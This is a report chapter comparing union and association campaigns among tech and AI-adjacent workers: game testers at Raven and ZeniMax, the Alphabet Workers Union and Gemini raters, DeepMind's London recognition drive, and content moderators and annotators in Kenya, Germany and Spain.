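Game testers play unfinished games repeatedly to find faults. They usually earn much less than programmers and often have temporary contracts, so they resemble raters more than the other groups in this section do. In December 2021 Raven Software, a Wisconsin studio that worked on *Call of Duty*, told about a dozen testers that their contracts would soon end. About 60 workers stopped work in protest. The testers then asked the studio's owner, Activision Blizzard, to recognise their union, which was part of the CWA.

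Activision refused and argued at the labour board that any unit should include all of Raven's roughly 230 employees. The board's regional official allowed the testers to vote alone. On 23 May 2022 they chose the union by 19 votes to 3.

Activision was thus asking for an industrial unit and the union for something close to a craft unit. The company had an obvious tactical reason. Only 28 testers could vote, about 12% of the studio, and in a wider unit the union would have needed many votes from people it had not yet recruited. Lockheed had taken a similar position in the 1940s, when some of its design engineers asked for a unit of their own and the company wanted to include the engineers at its subsidiary Vega. In a brief that *An Analysis of an Engineers and Architects Collective Bargaining Unit* (McCollum, 1954) reproduces, the design engineers' side replied that the two groups seldom met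 and that a larger unit would delay them. Their side expected small groups to organise first and unite later. If a small group of testers on an AI company's own payroll tried to organise, the company could likewise argue for a wide unit as a way to defeat these least-paid workers.

While the case was pending, Activision made about 1,100 temporary and contract testers permanent and raised their minimum pay to $20 an hour. It left out the Raven testers and said labour law prevented it from changing their pay during the dispute. The Raven testers got their first contract only in 2025, with guaranteed raises of 10% over two years.

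In June 2022, while Microsoft was buying Activision, it promised the CWA that it would stay neutral if Activision's workers organised. It wanted the union's support while regulators examined the purchase. It took a similar approach at ZeniMax, a games company it already owned, and recognised a union of about 300 testers there in January 2023. Designers, artists and programmers followed. In July 2024, 241 workers formed a union at Bethesda Game Studios, part of ZeniMax, and more than 500 formed one on the *World of Warcraft* team that includes both programmers and testers. Microsoft recognises twelve such unions in the United States, with about 3,000 workers.

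Because Microsoft recognised these unions voluntarily, the workers could choose broad units without a separate vote for professionals. ZeniMax's testers already had a union and kept their own contract, which gave them a 13.5% raise in 2025. In these games companies, unlike in the AFL's trades, the lower-paid workers organised first, and better-paid colleagues later organised through the same union, relying on the same promise from the employer.

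### Engineers and factory workers who reported dangers

Garner compares four people who warned of danger around 1970, two engineers and two factory workers. Carl Houston, an engineer, reported faulty welds in the cooling pipes of a nuclear power station in Virginia. He resigned when he heard that his employer was about to fire him, and nearly two years later he still had no job. Charles Pettis, an engineer on a road in Peru, predicted rockslides that later killed 31 people. He refused to charge the Peruvian government for clearing them. His employer eventually fired him, and his professional society did nothing for him.

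Edward Gregory, an inspector at General Motors, found a defect that let exhaust fumes into cars. The company dismissed him after he had been away to testify about it, but the United Auto Workers got him reinstated with back pay. Gilbert Pugliese, a steelworker, refused to pump oil into a river in Cleveland. The nearest union official would not help, but Pugliese's workmates threatened to walk out, and two days later he got his job back.

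Garner argues that a good contract would very likely have protected the engineers too, since most union contracts forbid dismissal without just cause. That is plausible, but the four stories come from a single book, were probably chosen for their contrast, and include no engineer in a craft union. The stories support having some union over none. The protection also helped the workers more than the public, since General Motors recalled the cars only after three years and at least four deaths.

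### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could join | Who drew the boundary of the unit | What became of the lower-paid group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAECT, 1933–46 | All technical employees | The union, but some engineers voted to stay out | Gains on work-relief projects, then a merger into an office workers' union |
| ESA, 1952–60 | Engineers' unions, some with technicians | Each local union, within labour-board rules | Mixed locals left, and their engineers later voted the unions out |
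| SPEEA, since 1944 | Engineers, later technicians | Bargaining history and labour law | Their own contract at Boeing |
| WashTech, from 1998 | Permanent and temporary staff | Microsoft and the staffing agencies | No contract |
| Raven testers, 2022 | Testers | The labour board, over the employer's objection | First contract after three years |
| *World of Warcraft* team, 2024 | Everyone from programmers to testers | The workers, with the employer's consent | The same unit as the programmers |

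The lower-paid groups did best where they had the same employer as the engineers or programmers. Boeing's technicians and the game testers won contracts under different union structures. Microsoft's agency staff could join a union open to everyone, but no company would bargain with them. Most annotators are in the same position. Changing which companies must bargain with them would probably make more difference to them than an AI engineers' union with broad membership rules.

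Engineers were also repeatedly reluctant to share a bargaining unit with technicians, from the electrical plants of 1944 to ESA. But technicians were a majority or a large minority in several of those workplaces, and the engineers feared being outvoted. Game programmers had less to fear because testers were a small part of most studios. At Google, raters would be the majority, so the 1944 vote is a better guide than the game studios to how its engineers might react.

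These cases don't show that one structure lasts longer than another. SPEEA has survived, but many other separate engineers' unions have disappeared. McCollum studied one at Lockheed's plant in Georgia that had lost its right to bargain by 1954. In 1998 more than 1,000 Lockheed engineers in Palmdale, California, narrowly voted to end their union's representation. Four years later a separate union of engineers in southern California lost a vote by 1,677 to 1,237 after a two-year feud, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported.

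A fair comparison of how many craft and mixed unions last would need a list of all those that technical workers tried to form, including campaigns that never reached a vote. No such list exists for these industries. The comparison would also have to separate the effect of a union's structure from that of the employer's attitude. The largest group of new game unions formed at a company that had promised not to oppose them, and no AI company has made a similar promise to its vendors' raters.

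## Case reports: unions of engineers and contractors at AI companies

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) in the United States is the closest thing to an industrial union at an AI company. Google staff launched it in January 2021 and opened it to employees and contractors in any role (Fortune, 2021).

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) set its dues at 1% of a member's total pay. A rater who earns $22,620 a year, the median in the union's survey of data workers, would pay about $226, and an engineer who earns $264,000 would pay about $2,640. The AFL's craft unions charged entry fees that kept poorer workers out, while the AWU gets most of its money from its higher-paid members.

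The AWU could be so open partly because it did not set out to win a contract. IT Pro's *Google and Alphabet workers agree to unionize* describes it as a members-only union that would not seek bargaining rights. An American union needs a bargaining unit and majority support only if it wants to force an employer to negotiate. A union that does not want this can admit anyone, but the employer can ignore it. The CWA already had members without bargaining rights, such as public university staff in Tennessee.

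The AWU tells prospective members in its *Frequently asked questions* that it has no fixed list of demands. Its examples of past work include supporting four employees whom Google fired around Thanksgiving 2019 and helping transgender contract staff who had trouble with their security badges. The union started with a little over 200 members and later reported more than 1,000, in a company with well over 100,000 employees. Steinhorn cites official figures that put union membership at 3.7% in American computer and mathematical occupations generally, compared with 10% in other industries.

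The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) does not separate engineers from contractors in its published totals, so the best guide to its less privileged members is the groups that have sought bargaining rights. The first was a small team at BDS Connected Solutions, a subcontractor that worked for Google Fiber in Kansas City. According to the AWU's *Campaigns* page, the team's members were already paying dues when they applied for an election, and in March 2022 they voted 9 to 1 for the union. The YouTube Music team in Austin followed, and then the writers and designers at Accenture. In December 2024 the Accenture group became the first AWU members with a contract at a Google office, according to CWA District 2-13, a regional body of the AWU's parent union.

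All three groups worked for vendors. The AWU has not won a bargaining unit of Google's own engineers, so its only members with a contract are lower-paid workers. This reverses the AFL's arrangement, in which craftsmen had the contracts and labourers had, at best, a federal local.

After the labour board ruled against Google in the YouTube Music case, the company's spokesperson told reporters that "we have no objection to these Cognizant employees electing to form a union", in a statement published by SHRM, an association of human resources managers. Google objected instead to bargaining with them itself, which it said was Cognizant's job.

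### The raters who work on Gemini

Raters had already won one raise through the AWU before Google launched Gemini. Many of them worked for RaterLabs, a subsidiary of the Australian data company Appen, and earned about $10 an hour. After a public campaign by the union, their pay rose to about $14 at the start of 2023. That June, Appen dismissed six raters who had spoken out about their work, then reinstated them after the union filed charges with the labour board.

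In January 2024 Google told Appen that it was ending their contract, and the work stopped in March. The AWU estimated that this would affect at least 2,000 people. The raise had lasted little more than a year. Google did not have to reverse the raise or dismiss anyone, because it could buy the same service from another firm.

The main grievance among raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, was that those employed through staffing firms earned about a third less than direct hires for the same job. Raters compared pay in group chats, and in late 2024 some of them formed a chapter of the Alphabet Workers Union. According to a September 2025 WIRED investigation, the chapter grew from 18 members in December 2024 to about 60 in February 2025.

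That was about 4% of the roughly 1,400 raters GlobalLogic was using in the United States. To get an election, a union normally needs signatures from 30% of the proposed unit, which here would be about 420. The raters also worked for at least eight employers, counting GlobalLogic and its staffing firms. An election at GlobalLogic alone might have left out the lowest-paid raters, unless the labour board found that GlobalLogic jointly employed the staffing firms' workers.

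Workers told WIRED that the company then made organising harder. It barred them from using its social chat channels during working hours, and in July 2025 it ordered staff in Austin back to the office. Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, sent a complaint to Hitachi and soon afterwards lost his job.

In August 2025 GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters in at least two rounds. Andrew Lauzon, the union member who had described managers telling raters to consult Gemini, was laid off by email on 15 August. When he asked why, the company cited a "ramp-down" of the project. Two of the laid-off raters filed charges with the labour board, alleging that the company had punished one for raising the question of pay and the other for speaking up for colleagues.

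It is hard to say how much of this was retaliation. The chapter had about 60 members in February, so unless it had grown a great deal by August, most of the 200 were not in it. Documents that WIRED saw suggest another motive, since GlobalLogic appeared to be using the raters' work to train a system to automate the rating. But the company was still hiring new raters while it let experienced ones go, which would be odd if it simply had too little work. Some raters may have been let go in retaliation and others because of automation.

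By the time of the layoffs, the raters had no contract and the pay gap remained. They had won public attention with the union's survey and a series of newspaper investigations. Google told WIRED that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct.

The AWU's open membership rules benefited the raters somewhat, because a union of engineers alone would have had no reason to help them complain. But the engineers in the union had no contract of their own that they could use to press Google, and most of their colleagues had not joined. The RaterLabs and GlobalLogic cases therefore don't show what a strong union of Google's engineers could do for raters if it wanted to.

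### DeepMind's London staff, step by step

DeepMind's staff organised over the use of AI for weapons and surveillance. In 2018, employee protests led Google to let a Pentagon AI contract lapse, and the company then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped that pledge in February 2025. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union.

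They joined through United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), the CWU's branch for the technology industry. Full-time tech professionals typically pay £8.70 a month, according to UTAW's *Join us* page. New members can use the legal helpline from the first day, but the union will send a representative for an individual problem only if it began after the member's first eight weeks. Someone who joins after a manager has threatened them over a safety complaint would get advice but no representative.

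By early May 2026 the branch's members at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Fortune's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize* (2026) and the CWU both describe a vote of union members, not of all DeepMind staff. If the branch still had about 300 members there, 98% would be 294 people, or about a quarter of a unit of 1,200. The true number was probably higher, since the CWU said unprecedented numbers had joined in the preceding months.

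On 5 May, UK staff at Google DeepMind sent management a letter giving it ten working days to recognise the CWU and Unite or agree to mediated talks. The Pentagon had announced a set of new agreements the previous week, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). John Chadfield, the CWU official who wrote the letter, said he hoped that "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary" (quoted in Computer Weekly).

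DeepMind's leadership replied on 19 May, the last of the ten days. It refused voluntary recognition but offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's publicly funded conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), that started the 20 working days for talks, which both sides could agree to extend. Without an extension, the talks would have ended in mid-June. The unions did not apply to the Central Arbitration Committee until 12 November, so either the talks ran well beyond the minimum or the unions spent the summer recruiting.

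In May the CWU expected a ballot "in the coming months", but on 1 December the staff were still waiting for one. Two pro-union employees told Steinhorn they hoped more than half of the 1,200 staff would vote and that most of those would vote yes. That could mean as few as 301 votes in favour. Such a narrow result would be valid under the simple-majority rule Steinhorn describes, but it would leave the unions in a weak position in any later argument with the company.

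The two employees also said that DeepMind resisted, first by trying to persuade staff that unions were undemocratic and, when that failed, by making legal arguments about what the unions could negotiate. They thought management had been "timid" compared with what people expect of a large American company. Both spoke anonymously and support the union, so their account of management's mood is one side's impression.

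They gave a plausible reason for it, though. DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has not laid anyone off in years. One employee said that now was the time to organise, before the company could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable too. The raters at GlobalLogic were in that position in 2025, training the system that might replace them.

### Who would be in the DeepMind unit

Published descriptions of the unit give its size and location but differ on which workers it covers. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) refers to "over 1,000 workers at DeepMind's London offices". Computer Weekly describes at least 1,000 staff tied to the London office. Steinhorn gives a figure of 1,200, and WIRED's count of about 1,000 covers staff "in product-focused roles".

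The last phrase would matter because a unit of product staff could leave out some of DeepMind's own scientists, or its administrators, which might account for the difference of 200 people between the two totals. But Steinhorn's sources describe researchers as central to the campaign and the main source of its bargaining power, which would be strange if the unit excluded many of them. WIRED's phrase is most likely a loose description of the London office's work.

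If the arbitration committee accepts the application and the two sides still disagree about the bargaining unit, the employer has five working days to list the categories of employees in it, where they work and how many are in each category. The British government's guidance, *Employers*, gives "technical and skilled but not managers" as an example of such a list.

A vendor's raters and moderators are outside the unit under either description. Contract cleaners and security guards are outside it too, although they are "at DeepMind's London offices" every day. A data worker could be in the unit only if DeepMind employed that person directly in London and the list included the job.

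### What the DeepMind staff want

The staff have made three demands, and the unions describe the most ambitious in different ways. In May, the CWU told the press that staff wanted to stop Israel and the American military from using Google's AI. In a later release, the union asked for a right of "moral refusal" on certain projects and an independent body to oversee ethics. Steinhorn's sources most emphasized the right to refuse, particularly for technology that lets an army automate killing or a government carry out mass surveillance.

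These demands would have different effects. A ban on military use would change what the company sells. A right to refuse would let workers follow their conscience without losing their jobs, but it would stop a project only if enough people with the necessary skills refused together, because the company could otherwise reassign the work. The effect of an ethics body would depend on whether it could block contracts or only comment on them, which the CWU's release does not specify.

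The demands in the CWU's release would also help different groups of workers. If DeepMind gave up military customers, a rater in Texas would no longer be grading answers for a model that an army uses. The right to refuse would cover only people whose contracts included it, so a GlobalLogic rater who objected to the same project would have to choose between doing the work and risking the job. An ethics body could easily take reports from vendors' staff if its rules allowed it. None of the demands deals with data workers.

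*Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson telling the news agency AFP, "We've declined the unions' request for voluntary recognition." The spokesperson described the request in narrower terms, as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. DeepMind now argues that staff could negotiate only over these if they won, and that management would still choose customers and technologies.

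The company is largely right on the law, since a ballot could not force it to discuss military contracts. The staff are relying instead on a recognised union's power to call a lawful strike over pay or working conditions. A company that fears losing researchers may prefer to give ground on ethics rather than face a strike. Sofia Liguori, a researcher and union supporter who resigned over the military contracts, told Steinhorn that companies could not afford a strike by the people who maintain their models, but added that DeepMind's staff were not close to one.

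Interest in unions may be spreading to other AI companies, but the evidence is thin. One of the DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were warming to the idea, partly because they feared that the company's governance would concentrate power. The same employee thought that American staff worried more about AI's threat to human survival than about military contracts.

### Google UK, Meta and Prospect

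Before the DeepMind application, the same two unions had tried to organise Google's wider British workforce in a campaign about jobs. The CWU's *Google Workers* page traces it to the mass layoffs of early 2023, when an organising committee pressed Google to follow the legal rules on redundancy and hundreds of employees signed letters of concern. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the committee's other complaints as repeated reorganisations, performance reviews, pay and the handling of grievances, with none about weapons.

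Unite and the CWU collected signatures for a petition to show the arbitration committee that most staff supported them. According to Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, anyone Google employed in Britain could sign "regardless of their nationality or immigration status". Some AFL unions, by contrast, had refused immigrants who worked alongside their members. The petition was not open to Google's employees abroad, and its wording also excludes contractors.

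The petition also shows Unite and the CWU cooperating, whereas the AFL's craft unions fought over which of them could organize a trade. Unite and the CWU applied jointly, let staff belong to both unions, and asked only that dual members identify themselves so that nobody was counted twice.

The Central Arbitration Committee published the case against Google UK Limited on 21 November 2025. The only document attached to its *CAC Outcome* (2025) is a note of the application's progress. A year later, a third union, Prospect, was recruiting Google's wider British staff to win recognition, so they evidently did not yet have a recognised union.

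Prospect, which has more than 160,000 professional and technical members, is closer to a craft union than Unite or the CWU. Its first success at a technology giant was an agreement with Meta, which the two announced on 21 September 2026, that lets it speak to Meta's 5,000 British employees (Kelly 2026, *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta*). Meta also agreed to tell its staff that they have a right to join a union (Collins 2026, *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees*). Prospect already had members at Meta, but Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union* describes this as its first formal agreement with the company.

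Google followed on 2 November, three days after the new legal right of access took effect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) puts the company's British staff at more than 7,000. Employers that keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000, so both companies would soon have had to concede most of what they agreed to. Google said the deal built on its existing work with "internal employee representative groups".

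Neither agreement grants Prospect union recognition. Prospect can now recruit members, and if enough people join, it wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI into its own workplaces. Its published aims at Google do not include control over what the company's AI is used for. Both agreements concern the companies' own employees, and Meta's gives Prospect no access to moderators who work on Facebook or Instagram through a vendor.

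| British campaign | Unions | Whom it concerns | Are vendors' staff included? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google UK | Unite and the CWU | People employed by Google in Britain | No | Application published in November 2025 |
| DeepMind | Unite and the CWU | 1,000 to 1,200 staff in London | No | Application made on 12 November, ballot expected |
| Meta | Prospect | About 5,000 employees | No | Access agreed in September |
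| Google | Prospect | More than 7,000 employees | No | Access agreed in November |

### Rules, units and payrolls

The second-to-last column is the same in every row, but no union rule explains this. UTAW, the branch that DeepMind's engineers joined, also organises content moderators. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut several hundred moderation and safety jobs in Britain, about a week before moderators in London were due to vote on recognition of the same union. The AWU has gone further, spending much of its effort on raters and other contract staff. Neither union has rules like the AFL's apprenticeship terms, citizenship tests or colour bars, and the dues are low.

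The bargaining units at Google exclude data workers because the unions asked for units that follow the company's payroll, and the law allows nothing wider. Unions with some choice have tended to ask for more people to be included. At Wikimedia, the same UTAW branch asked to include managers, and the dispute with the employer required a hearing on 29 October, Wiki Workers United reported. In Kansas City and Austin, the AWU went to the labour board on behalf of contractors first.

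Google's decision to buy the raters' work from vendors shut them out, and the law then let a union bargain only for workers on the vendor's payroll. By contrast, the AFL's craft unions often faced an employer who had craftsmen and labourers on one payroll, and still chose to bargain only for the craftsmen.

Open membership rules have had little effect on DeepMind's engineers so far, however. None has had to vote on a contract in which raters had more votes, or to give up part of a raise so that raters could have one. When engineers at American electrical companies faced that choice in 1944, most wanted their own unit. DeepMind's staff might decide differently, since they did not organize over money. The clearest sign of their view is their list of demands, which omits data workers. That may be an oversight by people who seldom meet raters, which would be easier to correct than a membership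 rule.

DeepMind's staff could put this right without changing the unit, because a union contract can bind an employer on how it treats its suppliers' workers, if the employer agrees. The staff could ask for minimum pay at the vendors, but Google would have a particular reason to refuse, because setting the pay of raters in Texas would help the AWU prove that Google jointly employs them. Google would risk less by promising not to have raters taken off a project for reporting a fault in a model. American law does not count removing a vendor's worker from a project as control over dismissal, so a promise not to do it would probably not count as control either.

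## Case reports: organisations of annotators and content moderators

Data workers in Kenya, Germany and Spain were organising before DeepMind's staff in London asked for union recognition, and engineers played almost no part. The moderators and annotators set up their own bodies or used those that local law provided. Their gains depended mostly on that law and on whether the client kept buying the work.

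### The African Content Moderators Union

Daniel Motaung, a South African, reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, the vendor whose staff later labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Sama fired him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in collective action, according to a TIME report that MediaWell excerpts. In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama over irregular pay, union-busting and poor mental health support. The suit asks for, among other things, the right to form a union and the same pay and healthcare as Meta's own employees, according to Context's *Mental trauma*.

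The healthcare was important for Sama's moderators. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that 81% of 144 Sama moderators who were clinically assessed had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The rate among all moderators could well be lower, because those who agree to an assessment may be in a worse state than those who don't.

In January 2023 Sama stopped moderating content for Facebook, and more than 200 moderators in Nairobi lost their jobs. Meta moved the work to another vendor, Majorel. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, 43 moderators sued, and Majorel would not hire the people Sama had let go. The moderators allege that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. The number of plaintiffs soon grew to 184.

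Content moderators in Kenya voted to form a union on 1 May 2023, Labour Day. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* reported that 200 people from Sama and Majorel, who together covered 14 African languages, attended the meeting. Other reports put the number at just over 150. The established Communications Workers' Union of Kenya helped them. By that autumn the organisers claimed about 400 members, including people from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, Ethiopia and South Africa who worked in Nairobi. Some joined in secret because they feared for their jobs.

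Kenyan employers have to recognise a majority union only once it has registered with the government. The organisers drafted a constitution and submitted their papers. James Oyange, the union's secretary, told Nonprofit Quarterly that about a year after the vote they had heard nothing from the ministry. He thought officials saw the vendors as investors who created jobs for young people, and saw the union as a threat to them. Sama had told Context that it applauded the union and would "happily engage" with such a group once there was one, but nobody could hold it to that without registration.

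Oyange said the publicity had brought a slight, temporary improvement in one market, and that conditions then worsened after Majorel merged with Teleperformance, a larger outsourcing company. He also said that a job application in 2023 went well until the recruiter stopped replying, and that a contact inside the company told him his name was too closely tied to the union. All five members of the union's steering committee believe that they lost their moderation or labelling jobs because of their advocacy, as they write with three academics in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025).

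### The lawsuits against Meta

The moderators have had more success in court than in bargaining, though no court has yet ordered Meta to compensate them. A judge suspended the dismissals in March 2023, and the court ordered the companies to keep paying salaries while the case ran. A speaker in a Tech Policy Press discussion said that Sama and Meta ignored the orders. The provisional finding that Meta was the moderators' primary employer came the same year. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let the case go ahead. According to a headline from Foxglove, the British group that supports the moderators, 185 of them could take Meta to trial (listed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

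In November 2026, seven years after Sama fired Motaung, the dispute was still going on. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Another 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

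A separate case, about hate speech on Facebook during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, is also relevant to the moderators. Kenya's High Court held that it could hear the case because Facebook was running a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it in December 2022. Sama stopped the work three months later. If Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over Meta because of a moderation centre, a company might escape later claims of this kind by moving its moderation abroad. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side.

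### The 1,108 redundancies of 2026

After 2023 Sama kept to annotation, which it considered less harmful than moderation. One contract was to label images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, to train Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses record. In February 2026 some of the annotators told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched footage of people having sex, using the toilet and handling bank details. They could see faces, and they had no way to flag footage that someone seemed to have recorded without consent.

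Meta ended the contract, and on 16 April, less than seven weeks after the newspapers published, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure, and allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* reports that Sama had asked for an extension and not got one. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating to enforce "standards of secrecy".

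The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with Meta wanting to distance itself from a privacy scandal, since the British data protection regulator had written to the company in early March and Kenya's had opened an investigation. Meta could have had both motives. The result was the same for the annotators, and most of the 1,108 had presumably never spoken to a journalist. Anyone at another vendor who thinks of reporting something now has to consider that the client might punish the whole office.

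The annotators were clearly safety-relevant workers. Their disclosure led two regulators to step in and prompted an American class action on behalf of people who had bought the glasses. The annotators had no union contract, and the ban on unfair dismissal that such contracts usually contain would have been hard to apply to redundancies that followed from the loss of a customer.

### The Data Labelers Association

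Kenya's annotators launched their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association, on 13 February 2025. In *Organizing Across Borders*, its president, Joan Kinyua, traces it to a workshop in Nairobi in August 2024, where German moderators described what they had won through their works council. The Kenyans decided they first needed an organisation with legal standing. People from different platforms and companies had already been talking to each other about low pay, and they began to hold regular meetings.

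Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that the association wants better pay, mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up members. It also runs mental health workshops, supports members who go to court and lobbies on legislation, such as a business law bill that it thinks would expose workers to exploitation by outsourcing firms and platforms.

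Kinyua does not say why she founded an association instead of a union, but the circumstances suggest some possible reasons. The moderators' union had by then waited more than a year for registration. Many annotators also work through platforms that do not accept that they are employers. Melake (2025), in *Data Work*, recounts that Kinyua lost her only income when one such platform, Remotasks, suddenly closed her account. Kenya's recognition rule counts the employees of a particular employer, so a union of people in her position would have had no employer to demand recognition from. An association can lobby and help with lawsuits without any employer's consent, but it cannot force an employer to bargain.

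The help came from outside the industry. Siasa Place, a Kenyan civic group, got the founders into policy discussions, and the lawyer Mercy Mutemi explained their rights to them. The AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Turkopticon, a group run by workers on Amazon's task platform, helped pay for the launch. DAIR is the nearest thing to a link with AI engineers, because its founder, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics. Kinyua admits that the association underestimated how much money and staff it would need after the launch.

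### Works councils and strikes in Germany

The Kenyans admired the moderators in Essen, where Telus, a Canadian outsourcing company, reviewed content for Meta. The Essen works council had obtained breaks away from the screen and special glasses to reduce eye strain. These gains are small compared with what Motaung is suing for, but the moderators had won them. Majorel's staff in Germany also elected a council. German law obliges employers to deal with a council whether or not they like unions, so the Essen moderators did not have to wait for a ministry or win a fight for recognition.

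TikTok's moderators in Berlin worked directly for TikTok, and the works council there represented more than 400 employees. Engineers at the same workplace would vote in the same council election, so the moderators had something like an industrial union's coverage without anyone having to argue for it. Andreas Hänisch, the council's deputy chairman, told a conference in May 2025 that the council had been hard to set up. Many of the moderators came from abroad and did not know their rights in Germany.

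That summer TikTok announced that it would lay off the 150 people in its Berlin trust and safety team and replace them with AI. Works councils may not call strikes, so the services union ver.di called them. The strikes lasted several days, and 60 of the staff protested near the company's offices. Ver.di and TikTok reached a settlement by the end of the year. Melake, who works with SUPERRR, a Berlin non-profit that supported the strikers, introduces the settlement with the words "Despite the workers' fight", which suggests that it did not save the jobs.

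The strikers had little to bargain with, because a company that has already decided to do without a team loses little when the team stops work, as in the automated-labelling case among the bargaining models. Melake doubts that software could take over the work and expects it to go to cheaper staff at outsourcing firms. Either way, the strike could affect only how much the company paid the team to leave. Some of the London moderators whose jobs TikTok cut shortly before their union recognition vote have since sued with Foxglove's help.

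### Barcelona

Moderators in Spain have also gone on strike, and organisers elsewhere cite those strikes as an example. But the largest Spanish dispute has been about job losses. Telus had moderated content for Meta in Barcelona since 2018, in six languages including Catalan and Hebrew. Meta ended the contract, and in 2025 Telus laid off 2,062 people.

The main unions negotiated a redundancy package with Telus. A smaller union, FIST, rejected the layoffs and sued both Telus and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The article reports that more than half of those laid off had already taken legal action over pay, which varied with the language they worked in, and that others had complained about the psychological effects of violent content. FIST calls the layoffs retaliation and wants everyone rehired.

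Lawyers for the two companies told the court in September 2026 that the layoffs were solely due to the end of the contract. Meta's lawyer described its relationship with Telus's local firm as "purely commercial". The court has not said when it will rule. If FIST wins, vendors in Spain would find it harder to use the loss of a client as a complete defence against retaliation claims. Even if it loses, the moderators will have received the redundancy terms that the main unions got for them, which is more than Sama's staff got with six days' notice.

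### Organising across borders

On 30 April 2025, unions from nine countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey, Poland, Colombia and the Philippines, launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, brought them together. Workers take part by joining a member union in their own country. The alliance aims to have platform companies face the same demands wherever they move their moderation. An alliance of this kind has no legal right to bargain in any country, so it depends on what its member unions can win at each vendor.

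Data Workers United is a looser organisation of data workers, researchers and activists that started with an online meeting in late November 2026. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people attended. The initiative comes from DAIR, SUPERRR and data workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany. Over the next two years it plans to offer training, connect people who do the same work and support them in labour disputes. It hopes to hold a global congress in the autumn of 2027.

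The money comes from The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, part of the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Data workers could hardly fund this themselves. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, most of those who gave their pay earned between $251 and $500 a month. If 400 members on $400 a month paid 1% in dues, the rate that the Alphabet Workers Union charges, they would raise $1,600 a month, less than eight engineers on Anthropic's average salary would pay at the same rate. A separate organisation of data workers therefore either stays very poor or relies on donors, who may lose interest after two years.

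| Organisation | Who may join | Do engineers take part? | Has an employer recognised it? | What it has won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Content Moderators Union | Moderators and other data workers, of any nationality | No, though researchers and lawyers help | No, and registration stalled | A brief improvement in one market |
| Data Labelers Association | Annotators in Kenya, on any platform | No, though researchers help | No | Legal standing and a part in policy debates |
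| Global moderators' alliance | Unions | Only through a member union | Does not bargain itself | A common platform |
| German works councils | Covers all staff at a workplace except senior executives | Yes, if the company employs any there | Yes, by law | Screen breaks and eyewear in Essen |
| Unions at Telus, Barcelona | The vendor's staff | No | Telus negotiated with the main unions | A redundancy package |
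| Data Workers United | Data workers, researchers and activists | Researchers do | Not a bargaining body | Too new to judge |

### Secrecy and short contracts

Pidoux and colleagues sent people in the industry an online questionnaire through the moderators' union. Of the 81 who replied, nearly all were moderators and most were in Kenya. The researchers do not claim that the sample is representative. Five in six respondents had no job at the time, and people who hear of a survey from a union are likely to have complaints, so the survey is better evidence of how the obstacles work than of how common they are.

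Workers sign confidentiality agreements before they have anything to complain about. Of the 63 people who answered the question about problems at work, 42 named strict confidentiality and 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. A moderator who has signed such an agreement may not be able to tell a union official which company the work is for, or compare tasks with somebody at another vendor. The agreement still applies after the worker leaves. At a meeting in Berlin in September 2025, data workers pointed out that they can't show a new employer what they have done, which makes losing their current job more frightening. Lawyers for Meta and Sama asked the court to stop Motaung from speaking to the press about his own case.

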